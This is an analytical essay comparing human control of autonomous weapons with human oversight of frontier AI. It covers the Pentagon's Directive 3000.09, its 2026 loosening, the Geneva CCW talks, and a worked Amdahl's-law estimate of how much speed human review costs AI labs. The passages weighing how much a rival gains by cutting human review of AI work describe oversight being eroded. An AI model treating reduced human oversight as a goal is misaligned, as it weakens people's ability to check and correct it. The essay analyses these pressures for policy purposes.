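# What restraint on autonomous weapons teaches about keeping human oversight of frontier AI under competition

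## The two oversight requirements and the case for comparing them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The United States issued its first policy on human control of such weapons in 2012, and states have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. A similar debate now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Those calling for human oversight of frontier AI want people to approve, monitor, correct or stop what an AI system does, or to decide whether to train or release it at all.

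An oversight requirement is a law, policy or promise that obliges a state or company to keep human control of its weapons or human oversight of its AI. Such requirements have the same weakness in both fields: a party that complies gives up time, money or capability, and its rival may not comply. A party defects when it drops a requirement, openly or secretly, to gain on a rival that keeps it. Merely expecting others to defect can persuade a party to defect first.

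Senior US defence officials have said that competitors' choices may compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The US military makes a similar point in its revised targeting doctrine, which was approved in April 2026 but not published. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its statement that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

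On the AI side, the clearest example so far also involves weapons. In February and March 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions", in a dispute that a supplier without such safeguards would not have had.

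### In, on and out of the loop

Human control of weapons is the requirement that people decide on a weapon's use of force, or can effectively limit and stop it. Many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", while the United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". No international forum has agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most detailed official definitions, though a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. It classifies weapons by the operator's role, however sophisticated the machine. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets, even though an operator can intervene and end the attack.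 The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to more common terms: a human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's choice, on the loop when it acts unless a person stops it, and out of the loop when it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

One drone can fit all three categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, which would put the human out of the loop. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

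The same goes for an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a fault in a company's software. The same agent can do this with the programmer in, on or out of the loop, and only its permissions differ. With the programmer in the loop, the agent proposes each command and waits for approval. With the programmer on the loop, it runs the commands while the programmer watches and can interrupt. With the programmer out of the loop, it works overnight on the live system and the programmer reads the result in the morning.

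An agent like this could also do damage in a conflict, for instance by breaking into an enemy's networks. The Department of Defense directive would not cover the agent, because it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Even within one military, a system can therefore fall outside both the rules for autonomous weapons and the rules for AI agents.

### Where people can intervene

Terms like "human in the loop" describe only the last moments before a system acts, but people also make decisions earlier. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that several states in the UN talks have pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over a weapon's entire life cycle. The two settings are fairly similar when compared over the whole life cycle.

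| Stage in a weapon's life | What people decide | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Whether to begin building the weapon | Whether to start a training run |
| Review | Whether the tested weapon may enter operational use | Whether to release the model to customers or the public |
| Activation | Where, when and for what mission to switch it on | Internal use: which tasks and permissions a model gets inside the company that built it |
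| Engagement | Whether to attack this target | Whether to allow a single agent action, such as running a command or sending a payment |

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. At the second approval, they check, among other things, that operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system and that someone monitors it for changes in its environment and use. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those of the approved version. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a new decision for each substantially retrained model.

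The Department of Defense also allows exceptions to the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for any weapon when there is an urgent military need. During an engagement, a weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from its operator. A careful company might set the same rule for an AI agent that exceeds its budget or strays from its task.

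The comparison is weakest for internal use. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises, so a weapon that has not passed its second review is not used in combat. A frontier model can do real work inside the company that built it, such as writing code, before anyone has decided whether to release it. A requirement that covers only release would miss that period.

Weapons oversight is becoming more like AI oversight in one respect. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If governments accept that, overseeing a weapon will increasingly mean overseeing software that can change while the drone looks the same.

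### Weapons as a dry run

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, published in November 2020, made the fullest early argument for learning from the comparison. The essay set out the position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for limits on these weapons. It addressed people who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and who thought drones were a distraction from it. It argued that governing autonomous weapons is a "dry-run" and a precedent for governing AGI.

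The argument is that controlling AGI would take coordination among states that distrust one another, and that methods for this are unlikely to develop quickly or without earlier work to build on. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, work on AI but tend to leave out military questions because it is easier to agree without them. They therefore get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate a dangerous race. Talks on autonomous weapons cannot avoid those questions, and if they succeeded, they would show rivals that each does better with some cooperation than with none.

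He listed seven parallels:

- A race is both natural and dangerous.
- Military involvement is inevitable for weapons and possible for AGI.
- Involvement by national governments is inevitable for weapons and likely for AGI.
- Secrecy is likely, along with information that is itself hazardous to share.
- Both raise major questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more explicitly with weapons.
- Unpredictability and loss of control are central problems.
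- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, later ones because they are competent.

Unpredictability and the danger of competent systems explain why anyone would want human oversight, but whether oversight survives competition depends much more on the race and on secrecy. The author argued that a party loses if it fails to compete, and also loses if competition sharply raises the risk to everyone. He added that when autonomous weapons fight each other, commanders need their own systems to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit that predictability. If the two sides also compete on reaction speed, their machines may respond to each other too fast for people to step in.

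He also claimed that autonomous weapons offered the easiest "win" in coordination among military powers. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them. The public disliked them too. He cited a European Union poll in which 73% supported a treaty, though he noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned it. Few companies yet profited from the weapons most in need of a ban. The ban he had in mind was narrow. It would start with cheap anti-personnel drones, which he thought gave major powers little advantage, and would leave automated ship defences alone.

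One reader immediately doubted that restraint would be an easy win. He wrote that defence companies could come to support these weapons, and that restraint would get harder the more useful the weapons were in battle. The author replied that easier subjects, such as internet connectivity, would teach little because the stakes were so low. Events since then support the reader's doubts. Just Security recounts that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was using the V2U by February 2025, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support.

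### What the critics replied

The essay appeared on two online forums, and the discussion under it anticipated much of the later debate.

Some doubted that AGI would be a military matter. One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come out of science and engineering or commercial services, and he did not see how treaties about warfare would help in that case. The author largely conceded the point, saying that if AGI developed in the private sector with governments in a secondary role, the weapons work would set less of a precedent and bodies like the OECD would matter more. Since nobody knew how AGI would develop, he wanted to plan for several scenarios. The Anthropic dispute seems to combine the private and military cases, since a private company built the system and a defence ministry fought over its rules as a customer.

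Another objection was that a ban would teach the wrong lesson, because the aim for AGI is safe and responsible development, and armed forces cannot practise that if they may not build autonomous weapons. The author answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so armed forces could still practise on many systems, including defensive and non-lethal ones. He wanted states to learn how to decide together which decisions people may hand to machines, and then enforce the answer. When asked what the landmine treaty had taught anyone about AGI, he said the Biological Weapons Convention was a better model.

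Another worry was that a treaty that achieved little might use up the goodwill that companies and governments would later need for rules on AGI. The author saw no reason to think the supply of goodwill was fixed and expected one agreement to make the next easier, but neither side offered evidence.

The objection about definitions has held up best. A commenter compared the line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons to the line between news feeds that do and do not show fake news. He thought a human-in-the-loop rule would change little, because a man in an office could satisfy it by pressing "confirm" every time without understanding the trade-offs the system was making. That would be nominal oversight, where the person assigned to oversee the system has too little time, information or authority to change the outcome. The author replied that a hard problem may still be worth solving,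 and that experts with very different views had produced good ideas when they met. When a second critic objected to new regulation in general, the author answered that militaries will have some policy on these weapons regardless, and that some of the better policies make sense only if other states adopt them too. The critics still wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign.

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as one particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether a human still selected those targets. The same difficulty arises whenever a person approves an AI agent's plan and the agent has to improvise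 after the first step fails.

### What decides whether a requirement lasts

In a footnote to the essay, the author dismissed the fear that a country that gives up these weapons will lose to one that does not. He wrote that nobody serious proposes giving them up unilaterally, because arms control agreements bind all their parties. This answers the fear only if the parties comply. For both weapons and frontier AI, whether an oversight requirement can last under competition depends on three questions.

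How much of a disadvantage an oversight requirement creates depends on the stage at which it applies. A review before development adds time to a project that is already long, whereas waiting for an operator to approve each shot can lose the engagement if the enemy's weapon fires without approval. The directive's exemption for defence against saturation attacks is consistent with this difference. A rival gains little by dropping a requirement that creates almost no disadvantage.

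Verification, or checking that a rival keeps a rule, is unusually hard when the rule requires human control, because the evidence is often in how the system is operated. An inspector could take an Altius apart and still not know whether its operator approves each target, and an AI agent's permissions can change with a setting. One proposed remedy for AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its models and processes.

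What follows if it is not kept? A court or regulator may impose a penalty, or a customer may walk away. Between states the usual answer is reciprocity, which means keeping a rule on condition that rivals keep it too. Some companies' policies contain a release clause, which lets the company relax its own rule when a competitor does not follow a comparable one. Leaving conscience aside, a party has reason to keep a requirement when

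*gain from defecting < chance that rivals notice × loss they would then impose*

so a costly rule that nobody can check is in trouble however severe the threatened response.

In the comments under the essay, its author and a reader disagreed about whether to leave conscience aside. The reader argued that a state can credibly deter rivals from building a weapon only if it is willing in principle to build one itself. The author held that if something is wrong, a state should be willing to refrain even when others do not, though an agreement would be far better. The reader accepted this for the very worst weapons, but thought that giving up other weapons alone would do net harm by weakening the country that did so.

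## What became of human control of weapons, 2012 to 2026

American officials kept their 2012 directive on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, then in 2026 began to loosen related policies and ordered a rewrite of the directive. The states that discuss these weapons in Geneva have never agreed on a binding rule.

### The rule the Pentagon kept

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Arms Control Today points out that the Pentagon has never clearly defined how much judgment is appropriate.

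The directive does not ban weapons that attack without a person's approval, and it sets no minimum level of human involvement for individual attacks. An autonomous weapon can enter service once it passes the two senior reviews, even if no operator will watch its attacks.

Most of the text concerns engineering, training and law. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and test it again when they change it. Lawyers check that the weapon complies with the law of war, and the armed services certify that its operators know what it can and cannot do. If a weapon uses AI, people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. People therefore exercise judgment mainly before the attack, when they design the weapon, approve it and decide where to switch it on.

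These requirements apply mostly to procurement. The exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships, and also those that protect drones and uncrewed vessels, where no crew's life depends on a fast response. This may help explain why the directive lasted through three changes of president, despite open rivalry with Russia and China. It required commanders to give up little that they would have wanted to keep.

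It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon has followed its own rule. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The requirements are public, but outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers approved, rejected or sent back for changes.

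### What the Pentagon loosened in 2026

The changes of 2026 began on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require in its contracts that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The later dispute with Anthropic was over this requirement. The instruction did not change Directive 3000.09, but was aimed at additional limits that suppliers might place on their own products.

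In April the US military approved its new targeting doctrine, the official procedures its forces use to decide what to fire at. Besides the sentence about "completely autonomous systems", the doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and then envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, which the doctrine presents as a normal stage of development.

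But the same document also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and it says commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It says relying on AI alone would raise moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon either, so it matters for what it tells officers to expect.

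On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted one of its stated aims as eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

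Gallego (2026) objected mainly on military grounds. He warned that a hasty revision that weakened testing could lead to weapons that fire on American troops. Adversaries might also manipulate poorly tested weapons into harming civilians in an allied country, hoping its government would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. If he is right, some oversight helps a country compete, and a rival that drops it may gain less than it expects.

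The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no finished text appears to have been publicly reported, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or completed the revision without announcing it. The latter is possible, since the Pentagon did not announce the targeting doctrine either.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, low-cost weapons. Drones were causing an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, which supported his argument.

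*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Sources disagree on how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and some of the planned budget powers may need legislation. According to the memorandum, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

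The approved mission of the command for uncrewed systems is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and officials with that mission have an incentive to treat a long review as a delay. The command does not in itself take decisions away from people, because a person can pilot a drone remotely. But the Army has already ordered faster fielding of equipment by fiscal year 2028, including "autonomous fires", the military term for artillery and missiles that operate with some autonomy.

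### The attempt to write human judgment into law

The Pentagon can easily change a directive because it writes the directive itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to stop it from changing the main requirements on its own. The committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process.

The draft is also more specific than the directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The draft bars AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

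Arms Control Today reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. This suggests that human judgment over weapons has support in both parties. But the senators did not want fewer autonomous weapons. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a robotics command much like the one Hegseth later announced.

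Any such law would also need people to enforce it. The draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds that year.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is weaker because it requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Arms Control Today described the Senate text's final passage as uncertain. Congress had not settled the final act when the National Law Review discussed the bill in October, so the human-judgment requirements were still a committee proposal without legal force.

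### The rule that states never agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. A review conference in December 2021 ended with a promise of more discussion (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). In *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, a campaigner's account of a later session, Varella (2024) called the result "the minority rule". One advantage of consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, since a treaty without them would mostly bind countries with little to give up.

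In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". "Elements" meant passages that a later agreement could use, and "without prejudging its nature" left open whether that agreement would be binding.

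By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on how to describe the weapons. But its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that consensus on any part depended on consensus on the whole text.

States struggled to agree on words for the human role. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". States also argued for a decade over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it, arguing that the group's mandate uses it. A rule that covers only lethal weapons could leave out systems designed to injure people or destroy equipment.

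Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. On 4 September, Reuters reported that the experts might fail to agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). According to a United Nations transcript, their chair later told diplomats that they had adopted their report by consensus that same day. The report did not settle whether the rules would be binding, which probably made it easier to accept.

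In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee decides by majority vote, so no single state could block the resolution, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

### Who wanted what in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

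The October vote and the CCW figure are not directly comparable, though the vote suggests a larger majority. The UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128, and a state could vote for negotiating "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

Opponents of a treaty mainly argue that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. An armed force must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon it uses. Supporters of new rules reply that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross says this makes those duties difficult to meet. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

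Russia led the opposition. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russia's objections to procedural rules forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, summarizing a Guardian report, says some negotiators accused Russia of deliberate obstruction. Earlier, in a May 2023 UN debate quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

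The United States also opposed a binding commitment, but negotiators told the Guardian that its delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The US delegation said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that same week. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the United States and Russia had both preferred a "code of conduct" in an earlier round of talks. A code would let a state endorse human control without accepting a legal limit that a rival might ignore.

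Israel resisted alongside them. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that all three countries resisted mainly because they did not want the future instrument to be binding.

China, like Iran, expressed support for a new protocol or at least openness to one. Earlier in 2026, however, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI. China's two positions may be compatible, because a voluntary declaration restrains only the states that take it seriously, whereas a protocol adopted by consensus would have Russian and American agreement. China may also have felt free to sound open because it expected others to block the protocol.

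Ukraine was also supportive, even though it was at war. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes how both armies had used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Ukraine's support is some evidence that a country under attack won't always reject limits on its weapons, though being open to a protocol is much easier than obeying one during a war.

The position of the large European countries is unclear. Antena 3 lists European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also names Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Because Russia resisted, some of these governments may not have had to choose.

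The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side fears that its own restraint will help a rival that shows none, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. This fear explains why many states are cautious, but not why several countries facing the same danger still asked for a treaty.

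### What the mandate to 2028 says

The conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which the expert group will work on in 2027 and 2028. The work will cover how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, how states should implement it, and other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, the Turkish outlet Anews reports.

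This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate. The experts must now write the instrument itself rather than only elements of one, and they must directly address its legal force. The consensus rule has not changed, so any state that resisted a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

News organisations described the same outcome very differently. The Guardian reported a collapse, while Reuters reported a pledge. ABC Color wrote that states had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the ICRC (2026) said they had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The confusion comes partly from the verb "elaborate", which commits governments to produce a text but not to be bound by it. InfoCom reported that one diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing, but it could have been much worse".

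The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Anews reports that she also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules. The obstruction therefore affected long-accepted rules as well as the proposed one.

States can still negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. Either route would avoid a veto, but countries that object would not have to join.

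### Failure or partial survival

Those who see the record as a failure can point to the timetable. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating in October 2027. The experts in Geneva will not recommend a legal form for their rules until 2028, and by then the US Army expects to be fielding some of the weapons in question. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said after the conference that killer robots were already here and that states had again settled for talking.

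On this view, the American rule lasted only as long as it required little sacrifice. Once cheap drones had proved effective in Ukraine and officials expected faster wars, those officials prepared to have people monitor attacks instead of approving them. The targeting doctrine fits this view well because it cites what adversaries might choose to do as a reason to abandon human control.

There is also evidence that the norm of human control has partly survived. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons, so the official could have defended them, but chose to deny using them. Senators from both parties accepted human judgment as a legal standard, and the American delegation in Geneva brought up human control while resisting a treaty. Critics can hold governments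 to a norm they still profess, as Gallego did when he listed the directive's safeguards in his letter.

But officials can easily profess a norm. The Pentagon's statement does not cover what it will permit next year, and outsiders cannot check it against the results of the weapon reviews. At most, the American record shows that officials still find it awkward to say they have given up human control. That awkwardness may slow a change of policy, but it is weak protection once a commander believes that waiting for a person will lose the battle.

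It is also uncertain how much of the loosening was due to rivalry. The United States had faced capable rivals since the directive was issued, and the decisions of 2026 came under an administration that was removing other AI oversight rules. A different president facing the same competitors might have kept more of the safeguards. However, the Joint Staff says the new targeting doctrine came out of a "comprehensive, multi-year process" of exercises and wargames, which would mean some of the work began before the administration took office.

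## How much speed human oversight costs

Officials who want to loosen human control of weapons argue that people are too slow, and AI companies have begun to report that people hold up their research. In combat, people have a fixed number of seconds to react before a missile arrives. In AI development, a delay means that work taking weeks or months finishes later. A delay that would be fatal to a ship can therefore be hardly noticeable to a company, though this may change as AI does more of the company's work.

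### Seconds in an engagement

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, flying at 850 metres per second, or about two and a half times the speed of sound. The crew has 25,000 ÷ 850, or about 29 seconds, before it hits. If an operator takes 5 seconds to check the radar track and approve a shot, about 24 seconds remain to intercept the missile, so keeping a human in the loop adds little delay here.

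Now suppose eight such missiles arrive together. One operator needs 8 × 5 = 40 seconds to approve a shot at each of them. The fifth approval comes at 25 seconds, but by the sixth, at 30 seconds, the missiles have already hit. Interceptors also take time to fly. If they need 10 seconds, only the first three approvals come early enough.

Requiring a person to approve each target barely weakens the ship's defense until the approvals take longer than the time available, and then the ship can be lost. A second operator would cut the approval time from 40 seconds to 20, and a radar that detected the missiles at 100 km would give the crew almost two minutes. But the attacker can respond to either improvement by firing more missiles.

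The crew can avoid the problem by making the human decision earlier. Before any attack, the commander approves a defended area and a period. For the next hour, the system may shoot at anything that flies towards the ship within 25 km at more than, say, 600 metres per second. The commander can take ten minutes to decide this because no missile is in the air yet. Approval then takes no time during the attack, however many missiles come. The operator is on the loop and can use the 29 seconds to stop the system if something looks wrong.

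The commander gives up the chance to look at each target before approving the shot. That matters little on the open sea, where few harmless objects fly straight at a ship that fast. It would matter much more if a drone had to pick out enemy soldiers in a town, because no description written in advance reliably separates them from civilians. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* similarly puts defensive turrets at sea in the lowest tier of risk and weapons that use machine learning to attack people in a higher one.

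Some engagements are too fast for a person even to interrupt. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, according to Brookings, while a defence system made by the German company Rheinmetall can respond to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. A grenade fired from 50 metres away at 250 metres per second would arrive in 200 milliseconds. The vehicle's crew can decide only whether to switch the system on.

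### When the radio link fails

Besides speed, armed forces want autonomy because a remotely piloted drone depends on radio signals, which an enemy can jam or manipulate. If the drone loses its link, the operator cannot approve an attack, however long the drone waits.

When a drone loses contact with its operator, designers can have it turn back, attack only a target the operator had already chosen, or choose its own target. The first two options preserve a human decision, but some missions fail as a result. More of them fail when the enemy jams more effectively, so an enemy can deliberately increase the disadvantage of keeping human control.

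Oversight also takes people, and Brookings notes that militaries cannot always fully staff their remotely operated systems and that overworked pilots burn out. At 5 seconds per drone, a single operator would need almost 14 hours to approve one attack by each drone in a swarm of 10,000.

Like militaries, AI companies have a staffing problem, but they have little problem with jamming. Their agents run on computers they own or rent, and no enemy is trying to cut the agents off from their supervisors. If a supervisor is asleep, an agent can usually wait until morning. The risk of losing contact with a weapon is one of the better military arguments for autonomy, but it gives an AI company little reason to stop requiring human approval.

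### The part of the work that AI does not speed up

Waiting until morning still costs time, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains the idea in words: speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck elsewhere, because the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. As a formula, it is

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

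where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, *s* is how many times faster AI makes that share, and 1 − *p* is the share that still moves at human speed. Here the human share stands for review, meaning the time people spend checking and approving.

If a project took 100 days before AI, including 10 days of human review, and AI doubled the speed of everything but the review, the project would take 45 + 10 = 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast as before. A rival that kept only 2 days of human review and gave the other 98 days of work to AI would need 49 + 2 = 51 days. That is almost 2.0 times as fast as before, and four days sooner than the company that kept all 10 days of human review.

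If AI is 50 times as fast, the 90 days shrink to less than two, but the review still takes 10 days. The careful company then needs almost 12 days and its rival about 4.

| Speed of AI on its share of the work | Overall speed-up with 10% human review | Overall speed-up with 2% human review | Advantage of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 8.5 | 61% |
| 50 times | 8.5 | 25 | 198% |
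| Unlimited | 10 | 50 | 400% |

The careful company loses more speed to review from one row to the next because everything around the review has become faster, not because the company has become stricter. A company could therefore promise human review in good faith while AI is slow and find a few years later that keeping the promise means giving up a great deal of speed.

This result assumes that AI does not help the reviewers. If software summarised each change and flagged the risky parts, the 10 days would shrink too. The result also assumes that everyone waits during the review, although in practice a team can often start on the next experiment. Finally, the formula holds the amount of review fixed. If AI produces far more code and people must read all of it, review will take more than 10 days.

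These figures depend most on the assumption that AI can speed up everything except review. But AI research also needs computing power, and large training runs take time no matter who plans them. Suppose 30 of the 100 days are spent waiting for computers, and AI cannot shorten that wait. With AI working at 50 times human speed, the careful company would finish about 2.4 times as fast as before AI, and its rival 3.0 times as fast. The rival's speed advantage would fall from 198% to about 24%. A shortage of chips would therefore reduce the relative delay caused by human oversight.

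### What the measurements of 2026 suggest

AI companies still seem to be near the top of the table, but analysts disagree about how near. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

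Outside estimates are lower still. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up of Anthropic's staff at around 1.55 times, with low confidence. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, used standard economic models to estimate a speed-up of more than 2 times from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that no other person has checked his mathematics, though Claude has.

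How much human oversight slows a company depends heavily on which estimate is right. This example again assumes that review made up 10% of the original work. If the overall speed-up today is 1.55, cutting human review to 2% would make the company only about 5% faster. If the overall speed-up is 4, the same cut would make it about 36% faster. A manager who believes the staff poll therefore has much more reason to cut review than one who believes Redwood.

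The division of labour between people and AI is changing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, though AL3 still involves close human direction.

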